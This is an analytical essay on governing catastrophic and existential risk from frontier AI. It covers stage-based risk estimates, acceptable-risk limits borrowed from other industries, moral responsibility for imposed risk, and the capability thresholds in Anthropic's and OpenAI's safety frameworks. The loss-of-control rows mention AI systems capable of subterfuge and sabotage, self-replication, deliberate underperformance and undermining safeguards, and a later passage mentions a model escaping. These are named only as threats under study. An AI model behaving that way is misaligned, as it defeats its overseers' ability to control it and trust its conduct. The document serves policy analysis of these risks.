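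An example with invented numbers shows how to combine such estimates. Suppose one group a year seriously attempts an attack, and that without AI it has a 50% chance of completing each of the five stages. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.5⁵, or 3.1% a year. If an AI model raises the chance at two of the stages to 75%, the yearly chance becomes 0.5³ × 0.75², or 7.0%, an increase of 3.9 percentage points. If four groups a year try, independently of one another, the same AI model raises the yearly chance of at least one success from 11.9% to 25.3%, an increase of 13.4 points.

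The AI was the same in both cases. A developer can run trials to learn how much its model helps at each stage, but it has no good way to learn how many groups are trying. Neither companies nor governments can complete the calculation alone. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points.

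Even a rough model like this helps identify which input affects the estimate most. If the estimate depends mainly on the number of groups, another month of testing the AI will not improve it much.

### Whether such numbers belong in policy

Estimates by different people can be similar partly because they use the same template. The AI researcher Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he put his own probabilities into the six claims without first looking at Carlsmith's. That is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but both used the same template. Across templates and outlooks, the figures in this section range from 0.01% to 66%. Carlsmith also warns that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being worried about them, and he expects this to have affected his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. A survey of specialists in AI risk would have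 the same problem, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it.

Many people conclude that such numbers should not be used in policy. Koessler and colleagues regard the unreliability of the estimates as the main argument against relying on numerical limits. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. In any field, risk estimates are unreliable for rare and enormous events, and more so for events nobody has thought of. A numerical limit also gives a company a motive to produce a low number, and estimating involves so much judgment that the company can usually find one that looks respectable. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction, and say that evidence of particular failures in present systems does not establish one.

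The reply is that a company that releases a model accepts whatever risk comes with it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that adds 0.01% to the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon. The company has accepted that increase whether or not anyone there has written it down. Carlsmith likewise argues that individuals' actions often express bets about the future even when they make no forecast. If nobody states a limit, the most recent decision in effect sets it, and outsiders can't dispute the figure because they never see it.

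This reply refutes the idea that refusing to estimate is the neutral choice, but it does not make the estimates any better. Whether they are good enough depends on the decision. An estimate that could be 1% or 40% is useless for choosing between two filters that differ slightly in quality, but it can still show whether the risk exceeds a safety limit. A 1% risk spread evenly from 2021 to 2070 is about one chance in 5,000 a year. In the transport of dangerous substances, UK safety authorities treat a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Even the low end of the range is therefore above a limit that a cautious industry has to respect, so someone who accepts the low end can skip the argument about the high end.

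The comparison would not persuade a strong optimist. A risk of 0.01% over, say, 2,000 years is about one in 20 million a year. Many industries would accept that risk for an accident that killed 1,000 people, though they might not accept it for one that killed everyone. So the estimates are useful in policy, but mostly for showing which beliefs a permissive policy requires.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose that companies define the risk they will accept, use it to help decide which AI abilities call for stronger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those abilities in day-to-day decisions. An estimate above the limit could still oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight if the methods for producing them improved. Stating the limit in advance helps even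 while the estimates are poor, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the estimate has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable.

### What a limit has to specify

A limit such as "the risk must stay below one in 1,000" means very little without a definition of what it covers. Koessler and colleagues offer a template with the numbers left blank: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

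The first choice in setting a limit is which accidents it covers. The US regulator of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million covering all three, which is about the sum of the old limits. Similarly, an AI developer that sets separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control has accepted a total risk of roughly the sum of the three, even if it has never added them up.

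The limit also needs a rule for which harms count as caused by the model. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the product. Applied to AI, that test alone would make developers answerable for a vast number of remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only harm that comes directly from developing, deploying or using the model. That would include misuse by criminals but not harm to workers whose jobs AI takes over. This rule makes the limit workable, but it excludes much of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by gradual disempowerment.

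US nuclear rules consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Location matters less for AI than for a reactor because an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere.

Then there is time. A period of 12 months would suit the way companies plan, but someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and that harm would fall outside the window. A yearly limit also hides how risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

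1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A risk limit of 0.1% a year allows about a 3% chance of catastrophe over 30 years (1 − 0.999³⁰) and a 9.5% chance over a century. To keep the 30-year total below 1%, a society would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 3,000. The total also depends on whether the limit applies to each year or to each new model. If a developer released five models a year, each with a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 30 years and 150 releases would be about 14%.

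The formula assumes that each year's risk is independent of earlier years. But part of the yearly figure may reflect ignorance about a fixed fact, such as whether a certain way of building AI is dangerous. In that case, each safe year is some evidence that the method is harmless, and the total risk grows more slowly than the formula implies. This offers little reassurance while developers keep changing the systems, because a safe year with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

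### Where to put the level

Regulators in other industries have mostly set risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept. Some have studied the risks of common activities such as driving. US nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal, its main competitor. Most seem to have reviewed and copied the limits of other industries, which may be why so many limit any one individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Regulators agree much less on limits for accidents that kill many people at once, as examples collected by Koessler and colleagues show.

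| Activity | What the limit concerns | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, US | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear power, UK | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | An accident that kills 1,000 | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
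| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident that kills 1,000 | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
| Nuclear power, Netherlands | An accident that kills 10 × N people | 1 in 100,000 a year, divided by N² |

The Swiss and British limits for the same number of deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Anyone who applies an existing limit to AI can therefore find one that supports almost any conclusion, and has to explain why they chose that industry.

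The Dutch rule shows another problem. It divides by N² to reflect a special dislike of large accidents, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. For 1,000 deaths, the limit is one in a billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for extinction, but if one extends it to the 8 billion people now alive, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. No test or expert judgment could ever show that a company had met it. A limit for existential risk has to be strict, but evidence also has to be able to help us judge whether a company meets it. Simply extending the curves of other industries will not produce such a limit.

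Many industries combine a fixed limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing it. If the risk is above an upper limit, the activity may not go ahead, whatever it would cost to make it safer. If the risk is below a much lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce it further. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The idea comes from a 1974 British law on health and safety at work, and the nuclear, aerospace and shipping industries have all used it. Critics find it vague, and some think it discourages innovation and makes people too cautious.

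For AI, the danger lies in adopting the middle part without the upper limit. A developer might apply every safeguard that anyone knows how to build and still face a 10% chance of catastrophe. Without an upper limit, the developer could proceed because the risk would be as low as practicable. The duty to improve is still valuable. Unlike a single fixed limit, it requires a developer whose risk is below the upper limit to add a cheap safeguard when one becomes available.

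A third approach is to weigh costs and benefits directly. Few regulators have done this systematically, and the main exception is in shipping. Regulators there worked out how much benefit society should get from an activity for each death it risks. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this kind of analysis, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. But revenue would be a poor measure of those benefits, since it would miss much of the value of a fundamental scientific advance. The analyst also has to decide how much to care about future generations. For existential risk, this choice can outweigh everything else in the calculation, because most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future.

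Because the estimates are uncertain, the analyst has to choose whether to err toward a stricter or a looser limit. If the analyst sets the limit too low or overestimates the risk, society loses benefits and spends money on safeguards it didn't need. The opposite mistakes harm people. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety where the harm is larger and harder to reverse, which implies the widest margin for existential harm, the largest and least reversible kind.

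In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith weighs the risks and benefits without a formula. He writes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence are serious but do not currently justify the existential risk of building it. He thinks this is probably true even for an entirely selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to catch up. The argument is plausible if waiting reduces the risk. Someone who is old or seriously ill might reasonably disagree, because a delay of a few years could mean they miss the treatment they need. A limit based on weighing risks against benefits has to decide between people in such different positions, and it cannot settle the separate question of whether the people exposed to the risk consent to it.

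Each of these approaches requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally decide, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company and the company has a reason to set the limit high. They still think companies should start setting limits themselves, because regulators have not done so.

### No worse than the competition

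Developers may prefer to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the part of the risk that one model or decision contributes, rather than by absolute risk, which is the whole chance of a given harm. Marginal risk is usually the sensible measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because no developer can be responsible for every attack. Koessler and colleagues insist that it be stated in percentage points or numbers of deaths, not as a proportion. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be a disaster, while the same increase in deaths from sharks would hardly show in the statistics. For a danger that AI creates, such as a rogue system, there is no earlier level to subtract, so the whole risk should count.

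The estimate of how much risk a new model adds depends on what it is compared with. A developer can compare it with a world without AI, with its own previous model, or with the best model its competitors sell. Comparison with competitors makes almost any release look harmless, because a rival usually has something similar. It also lets the total risk grow with each release. If each new model may add 0.1 percentage points of risk to whatever is already on the market, 20 releases by any mix of companies can raise the risk by two points without anyone breaking the rule. Fixing the baseline at a stated date would prevent this, but the estimates would become harder to make as time passed.

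Comparison with expected rivals is even worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will, which would help make that assumption true.

The case for going ahead nevertheless rests largely on competition. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith writes that no developer, including Anthropic, has a plan to reduce the risk to a level that a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, but he thinks a time may come when it should leave the race.

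That justification depends on what the rival would do in response. Suppose a careful company would run an 8% risk of catastrophe, and a careless one 10%. If the careful company's work keeps the careless one from building its system, the total risk falls from 10% to 8%. If both go ahead, and the two risks are independent, the total is about 17%. A developer that uses this justification should therefore produce evidence that its work displaces its rivals' work, which a standard of "no worse than the competition" does not require.

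## Working out who is morally responsible

A developer could keep its risk of catastrophe below a published limit and still owe an explanation to the people who bear that risk, most of whom had no say in the limit. The moral part of a framework has to establish when one party may endanger others, and who is responsible when many parties contribute to the danger.

### Imposing risk without consent

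Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian there will die, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for consent. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight probability of a rights-violating harm also violates the person's rights. If it does, driving and much of ordinary life are wrong. Otherwise, there must be a threshold probability above which imposing the risk violates rights, and Nozick saw no credible way to set that threshold in a tradition that counts stealing a pin as a violation.

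The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains that other moral theories have similar trouble. If imposing a risk required everyone's actual consent, any resident could veto any car. Utilitarians who go by expected deaths avoid this problem, but they have to expose one person to a 90% chance of death rather than a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than one.

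Besides thresholds, *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines another solution, which is to stop treating the right as absolute. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) holds that people have a right not to face relevant risks from others without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to act in ways that endanger others. To balance such claims, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from being allowed to drive.

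AI development does badly on Hansson's test so far. A farmer who has never used a chatbot poses no danger to an AI company comparable to the one it poses to her. She might still gain from AI, for example through better medicine, and if such gains were large and widely shared, the exchange could be fair. But a developer that relies on this argument has to show that people like her benefit overall, which a figure for total economic growth wouldn't do.

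Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, identify a complaint that people could have about a risk even if they benefit on balance. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One man, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". The cars never injured the protesters, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company wronged them because their safety depended on people whose decisions they could neither check nor contest. They call this domination. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could stop at any time.

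This account suits AI better than a demand for individual consent. Eight billion people can't each give consent, but a public body can inspect a company on their behalf, demand reasons and refuse permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on November 30, 2026 that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if he means it, this is a kind master's promise, since Anthropic decides both what to believe and whether to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the same essay asks for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Such a law would largely answer the objection.

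### When the risk is to everyone

If each of the world's 8 billion people independently faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same if there is instead a single one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together. But the independent risks would almost certainly kill thousands of people, while the shared risk would almost certainly kill nobody but might end humanity. A theory based only on the prospects of each living person provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

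Contractualists, who think a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about whether to judge it before or after the outcome is known. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that judging it afterwards is still defensible. The timing matters a lot for a vaccine that saves many people and kills a few, because it improves everyone's prospects beforehand but leaves a few with a grave complaint afterwards. The survivors can at least point to the lives the vaccine saved, whereas after an extinction nobody would be left with a benefit to set against the loss.

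The philosopher Hans Jonas put future people at the center of *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbors and contemporaries, but modern technology can change the conditions of life for people who don't yet exist. They can't consent, bargain or give anything back, so his model was a parent's duty to a newborn child rather than a contract between equals. He held that people may gamble with their own lives, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity in the hope of improvement. Where forecasts conflict, he thought the bad one should get more weight. He did allow people to risk everything to avert a supreme evil. So Jonas would not accept cures and wealth as reasons to gamble with AI, but he might accept preventing a worse disaster as a reason.

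Nick Bostrom reaches a similar priority by arithmetic in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. As a rule of thumb, he recommends maximizing the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. The calculation depends on counting the absence of possible people as a loss, which some views in population ethics reject. It also leaves out consent, so a company that lowered the total risk would satisfy the rule no matter how many people objected.

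Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores a rule that doesn't depend on counting lives. In one version, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle, such as the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing. Extinction is about as clear a case as possible, and the rule applies even when nobody can agree on its probability. But inaction can also carry irreparable risks, for instance from a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. The rule then seems to forbid both acting and not acting, so a decision-maker has to compare probabilities again.

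Anyone who starts a framework from safeguards has already taken a position on moral responsibility. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that work on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow human values assumes that someone should build it.

### The problem of many hands

Disasters in complex systems usually have many contributors, and each one's part may look too small, too remote or too innocent to justify blame. This is called the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum found it at several levels of computing. No one person in a company makes all the decisions about a product, separate teams write its parts, and those parts rely on software from elsewhere. People also define their jobs narrowly. According to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), engineers may focus on the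 quality and safety of one product and managers on revenue, so neither takes responsibility for wider effects on society.

A strict definition of responsibility makes the problem worse. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine two factories that have each accumulated 20 kilograms of a pollutant, where either load is enough to do the damage. If a factory is responsible only when it could have prevented the damage whatever the other did, then neither is ever responsible, even if only one dumps its load, because either factory could have caused the damage alone.

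A weaker test of causation avoids this. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, treat a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. If both factories dump their waste, and each load is enough to do the harm by itself, then each factory is a cause, even though the other's waste would have done the same harm. Under this test, a company that releases a dangerous model would be among the causes of a disaster even if a rival's model would have led to the same result.

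### Kinds of responsibility

Being a cause doesn't make someone blameworthy. People use the word "responsible" in several senses, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

*Causal* responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. *Role-based* responsibility is the set of tasks and duties attached to a position. *Forward-looking* responsibility is an obligation to bring something about or prevent it, whether or not that is part of anyone's job. *Backward-looking* responsibility means being answerable for something that has happened. According to Porter and colleagues, a person is responsible in this last sense only if they were a cause of what happened, could have chosen otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care.

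| Party | Causal | Role-based | Forward-looking, beyond the role | Backward-looking: when blame is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and releases the model | Test it, guard it, stop if safeguards fall short | Support rules that would bind it too | It could foresee the danger and went ahead |
| Staff | Write code, run tests, watch alarms | Do the work honestly and report faults | Speak up about dangers outside their own job | They hid a danger they could have reported |
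| Board | Approves plans, budgets and leaders | Oversee management | Consider outsiders who would bear the harm | It approved a launch without asking for evidence |
| Investors | Supply money, and may press for speed | Serve the people whose money they manage | Make safety a condition of funding | They knew the danger and pushed to cut safeguards |
| Users | Usually contribute little; a criminal may be the main cause | Professionals check the output they act on | Report dangerous behavior | They misused the model or ignored a visible danger |
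| Governments | Fund, buy, permit or fail to prevent | Protect the public and enforce the law | Seek agreements with other states | They had warning and the power to act |

A government that fails to prevent a disaster is still responsible for it in one sense. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) distinguishes between bringing about an outcome, allowing it, and belonging to a group that together brings it about. Investors will often belong to such a group.

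The condition about foresight applies strongly to developers. A company that has published a policy on how its models might cause mass deaths can hardly claim afterwards that it never considered the possibility. It can't blame the model either. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can be causes and perform tasks but can't bear moral responsibility, because they can't choose to act otherwise than they do.

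People often blame whoever was closest to the accident. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Porter and colleagues write that the safety driver had been negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a wider failure. A developer could create one by asking a night-shift employee to watch thousands of AI agents and stop any that misbehave. If nobody could do that job in the time available, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

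### If others would build it anyway

Developers accused of gambling with other people's lives can answer that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part. They can argue that if a careful company stays out, careless ones will do the work and everyone will be in more danger. By taking part, the company can study the most capable models, develop precautions that rivals copy, and advise legislators from experience. Carlsmith considers this argument the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence. Nobody consented to the risk, but the company can tell each person exposed to it that it has made them safer. Jonas's exception might also apply, since the company gambles only to prevent a worse gamble.

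There is some evidence that rivals copy each other's precautions. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI followed.

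The simple argument that others would build it anyway excuses every participant at once. If five companies make this argument, each may be right about the other four, even though all five could have refrained together. The version in which a company claims to be more careful than its rivals is harder to abuse, because five companies can't all be more careful than the average of their rivals. But all five can believe they are, so someone with no stake in the claim needs to check it.

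The argument also depends on a guess about a world that nobody will observe. Practical Ethics' *'But it will happen anyway'* (2009) treats the inevitability of a technology as an empirical claim and denies that it is true in general. The word "anyway" also leaves out when the technology would be built and by whom. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, "others" means mainly one other company, and either of the two could delay the technology considerably by stopping. The delay would be valuable if researchers used the time for safety work. But the staff and money might move to the rival. Nobody knows how much of this would happen, and the company making the estimate has a financial interest in concluding that stopping would achieve little.

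A careful company that regrets the race to superintelligence may also speed it up by joining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic may spread good practices, but that by racing it also induces others to race. As an invented example, suppose a careless company's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careful company's carries 6%. Each has an even chance of finishing first, after which the other stops. The careful company's entry then cuts the total risk from 10% to 8%. But if competition leads the careless company to skip tests, raising its own risk to 15%, the total becomes 10.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Its entry increases the total risk whenever competition pushes the careless company's risk above 14%.

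Mowshowitz, in his commentary *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads an earlier Amodei essay as a flat statement that others will go ahead regardless. He has since suggested that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which is a good test of how much Amodei's case depends on that claim. In November Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be made safe. Only the first depends on what others do. If a company would refuse a pause that bound all its rivals, its real case rests on the benefits and on its own confidence in safety. The people exposed to the risk have at least as good a claim to judge both as the company does.

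Even a developer that can show outsiders that its presence lowers the total risk has to be willing to stop if other developers do. It is still one of the causes of whatever happens, and it owes people an explanation for its choices.

### Dissent and resignation

Individual employees are also tempted to reason this way. An engineer with doubts may stay quiet, believing that the company would replace anyone who objected, perhaps with someone less careful. That is sometimes true, but skilled researchers are scarce, and Amodei's story about recruits suggests that companies notice what such people want.

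Employees' duties depend on what they know and what they can affect. Someone who finds a dangerous result should record it and report it to a person with the power to act. If nobody acts, they should refuse to help conceal it, and may have to refuse the work itself. If the company is misleading the public about a grave danger, loyalty to an employer is a weak reason for silence. These duties can be hard to carry out. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* describes a study in which many developers felt constrained by organizational pressure or fear of retaliation, though a news summary is weak evidence of how common this is. When managers put heavy pressure on an employee, some of the blame shifts from the employee to them.

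Resignation is right when staying would mean taking part in wrongdoing, but it is a more doubtful way to prevent harm, because it removes a witness and possible objector from the place where decisions are made. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with helping bring safety concerns into the mainstream. A column in The Blaze, *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), replied that Coxon's credentials made specifics essential: which decisions endangered people, what the evidence was, and which safeguards would help. It is reasonable to ask for those specifics before the public acts on a warning, but a person can reasonably resign without first proving the danger to everyone else. Some specifics may also be confidential or dangerous to publish, so staff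 need someone outside their chain of command whom they can tell privately.

### Writing duties that can guide action

Some frameworks put most of the duties on individuals. In *It's Not the AI*, Steffen, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose ten commandments for using AI, including limiting dependence on it, protecting privacy and treating its output as a proposal to verify. They address parents, colleagues and workplace experts, and conclude that the matter is "up to each of us". This advice is useful against the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which consists partly of millions of small decisions to delegate to machines. But a student who limits her use of AI may fall behind classmates who don't, and no user can inspect a training run or stop a model from escaping. A duty to verify everything could also make professionals the crumple zone, blamed for failures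 they had little control over.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate, on scales from 1 to 5, who is vulnerable to 24 AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. For most risks, developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators had median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5. Members of the public who are affected by AI had medians of 2 to 3 for responsibility but 4 to 5 for vulnerability. A similar gap exists in aviation and medicine, where enforced standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act. Saeri and colleagues think such mechanisms are still weak or missing for AI. Their ratings combine obligation, capability and causal influence in one number, so a high score for governments may mean that nobody else could stop the danger, and doesn't mean that experts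 think governments cause it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of extinction gives states an international obligation to regulate AI.

A duty can name the right party and still be too vague to guide anyone. One example is the tenth commandment of Steffen and colleagues, which is to commit to oversight. A proposal that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more specific about who must do what, for whom, and by when. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. A complete duty also includes a consequence for breaching it. If the report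 is late, for instance, the agency might impose a fine or forbid new training until it arrives.

Porter and colleagues add criteria for whether a duty is sensible to assign. It should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and consistent with the person's other duties. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date should not certify that the model is safe.

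When a duty protects everyone, it is hard to say to whom the people who hold it are responsible. Future people can't complain about a breach, and most living people wouldn't know that one had occurred. Someone has to hold the claim on their behalf, and would need access to the evidence and the standing to object. In practice this is probably a regulator, though regulators answer to voters who are alive now.

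After extinction, nobody would be left to blame or compensate anyone, but blame is useful before then. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of someone who agrees to make sure that an algorithm doesn't discriminate against women. If an audit later finds that it favors men, blaming that person is appropriate. A framework for existential risk can work in the same way if it treats a skipped test, a hidden result or an ignored alarm as a breach and penalizes it even when no harm follows.

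## Setting capability thresholds and testing for them

A duty to stop when a model becomes too dangerous is useful only if someone can tell when that has happened. Nobody can directly measure the probability of catastrophe, so developers watch for abilities that would raise it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards.

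### From a risk limit to an if-then rule

Campos and colleagues propose an if-then rule for developers. If a key risk indicator, such as a test score, reaches a set level, then a key control indicator must reach its own set level before the developer goes further. The developer works out both levels in advance from its risk tolerance, so nobody has to estimate the chance of disaster just before a launch.

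Let U be the yearly risk from an unprotected model at the threshold, and s the share of that risk that the safeguards remove. The residual risk is

R = U × (1 − s).

To keep the remaining risk R at or below a limit L, safeguards must remove a share s of at least 1 − L/U, where U is the risk without safeguards. For example, if U is 2% and L is 0.1% (both invented figures), the safeguards must remove at least 95% of the risk.

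This calculation works only if the test score tracks the danger. If U, the risk without safeguards, is really 6%, safeguards that remove 95% of it leave a risk of 0.3%, three times the limit. The safeguards must also work as well in use as in the laboratory. If they remove only 90% of that 6%, the remaining risk is 0.6%. Developers can count blocked attempts, but the formula uses the share of risk removed, which may be different. For example, if experts make 5% of the attempts but account for half the danger, a filter that stops everyone except the experts blocks 95% of attempts but removes only half the risk.

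The two indicators also have to concern the same route to harm, since a filter on a chatbot doesn't stop thieves from copying the model and running it without the filter. Safeguards have to be ready before the model gains the dangerous ability, so the developer needs a margin between the level that prompts action and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a sixfold scale-up of the model. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

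### What the thresholds are

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical could open up unprecedented routes to such harm and also needs safeguards during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July 8, describes a separate threshold for each danger. For each threshold, it lists the company's own plans and the measures the whole industry should take, which Anthropic no longer promises to take alone.

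| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. **CB-2:** can stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one | **High:** gives novices meaningful help to create known severe threats. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people |
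| Cyber | Tests models for cyber ability, but reports the results separately from its evaluations under the policy | **High:** amplifies existing routes to severe harm. **Critical:** without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has helped to double the rate of AI progress | The same two general levels, applied to AI self-improvement |
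| Loss of control | People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much likelier | No levels in the 2025 framework; OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research topics |

The companies set similar thresholds for biology but treat loss of control very differently. Anthropic's threshold for loss of control depends on use as well as ability, so a model could cross it without changing if the company gave it more access, which no laboratory test would detect. OpenAI sets levels only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that the danger be measurable. That is a reasonable condition for a threshold, but it excludes the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and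 colleagues describe, which has no agreed measure.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, it still used the High and Critical levels to classify its new model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also described a safety review that every model must pass before moving to the next stage of development or deployment.

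### Doubling the rate of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met by what Anthropic calls dramatic acceleration, meaning that AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as useful. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the yearly gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

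Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Researchers improve algorithms, but other people still have to build the data centers. Experiments take computing time however quickly people write them, and the easy discoveries tend to come first. The table extends Anthropic's example, holding the growth in computing power at 3-fold. The second row assumes, purely for illustration, that the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research effort.

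| What changes | Gain from algorithms | Effective scale-up in a year | Rate of progress against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| Researchers become twice as productive | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic progress doubles | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress triples | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

Under the square-root assumption, researchers would have to become nine times as productive to reach the threshold, so staff who truthfully say that AI has doubled their output could still be far below it. Anthropic's February 2026 wording allowed either reading, and it clarified in April that it meant progress in AI abilities.

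To show that a model had crossed this threshold, a company would need a measure of general ability that still distinguishes between its best models, and a baseline to compare it with. Anthropic uses the faster of two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it observed without such help over at least three model generations. The second baseline gets older every year, because AI now contributes to each new model. The company would also have to separate the effect of automation from the effects of added staff and computing power. It could give similar research teams equal computing budgets and let only some of them use the newest model. This would measure how much AI speeds up a project, but not the whole field.

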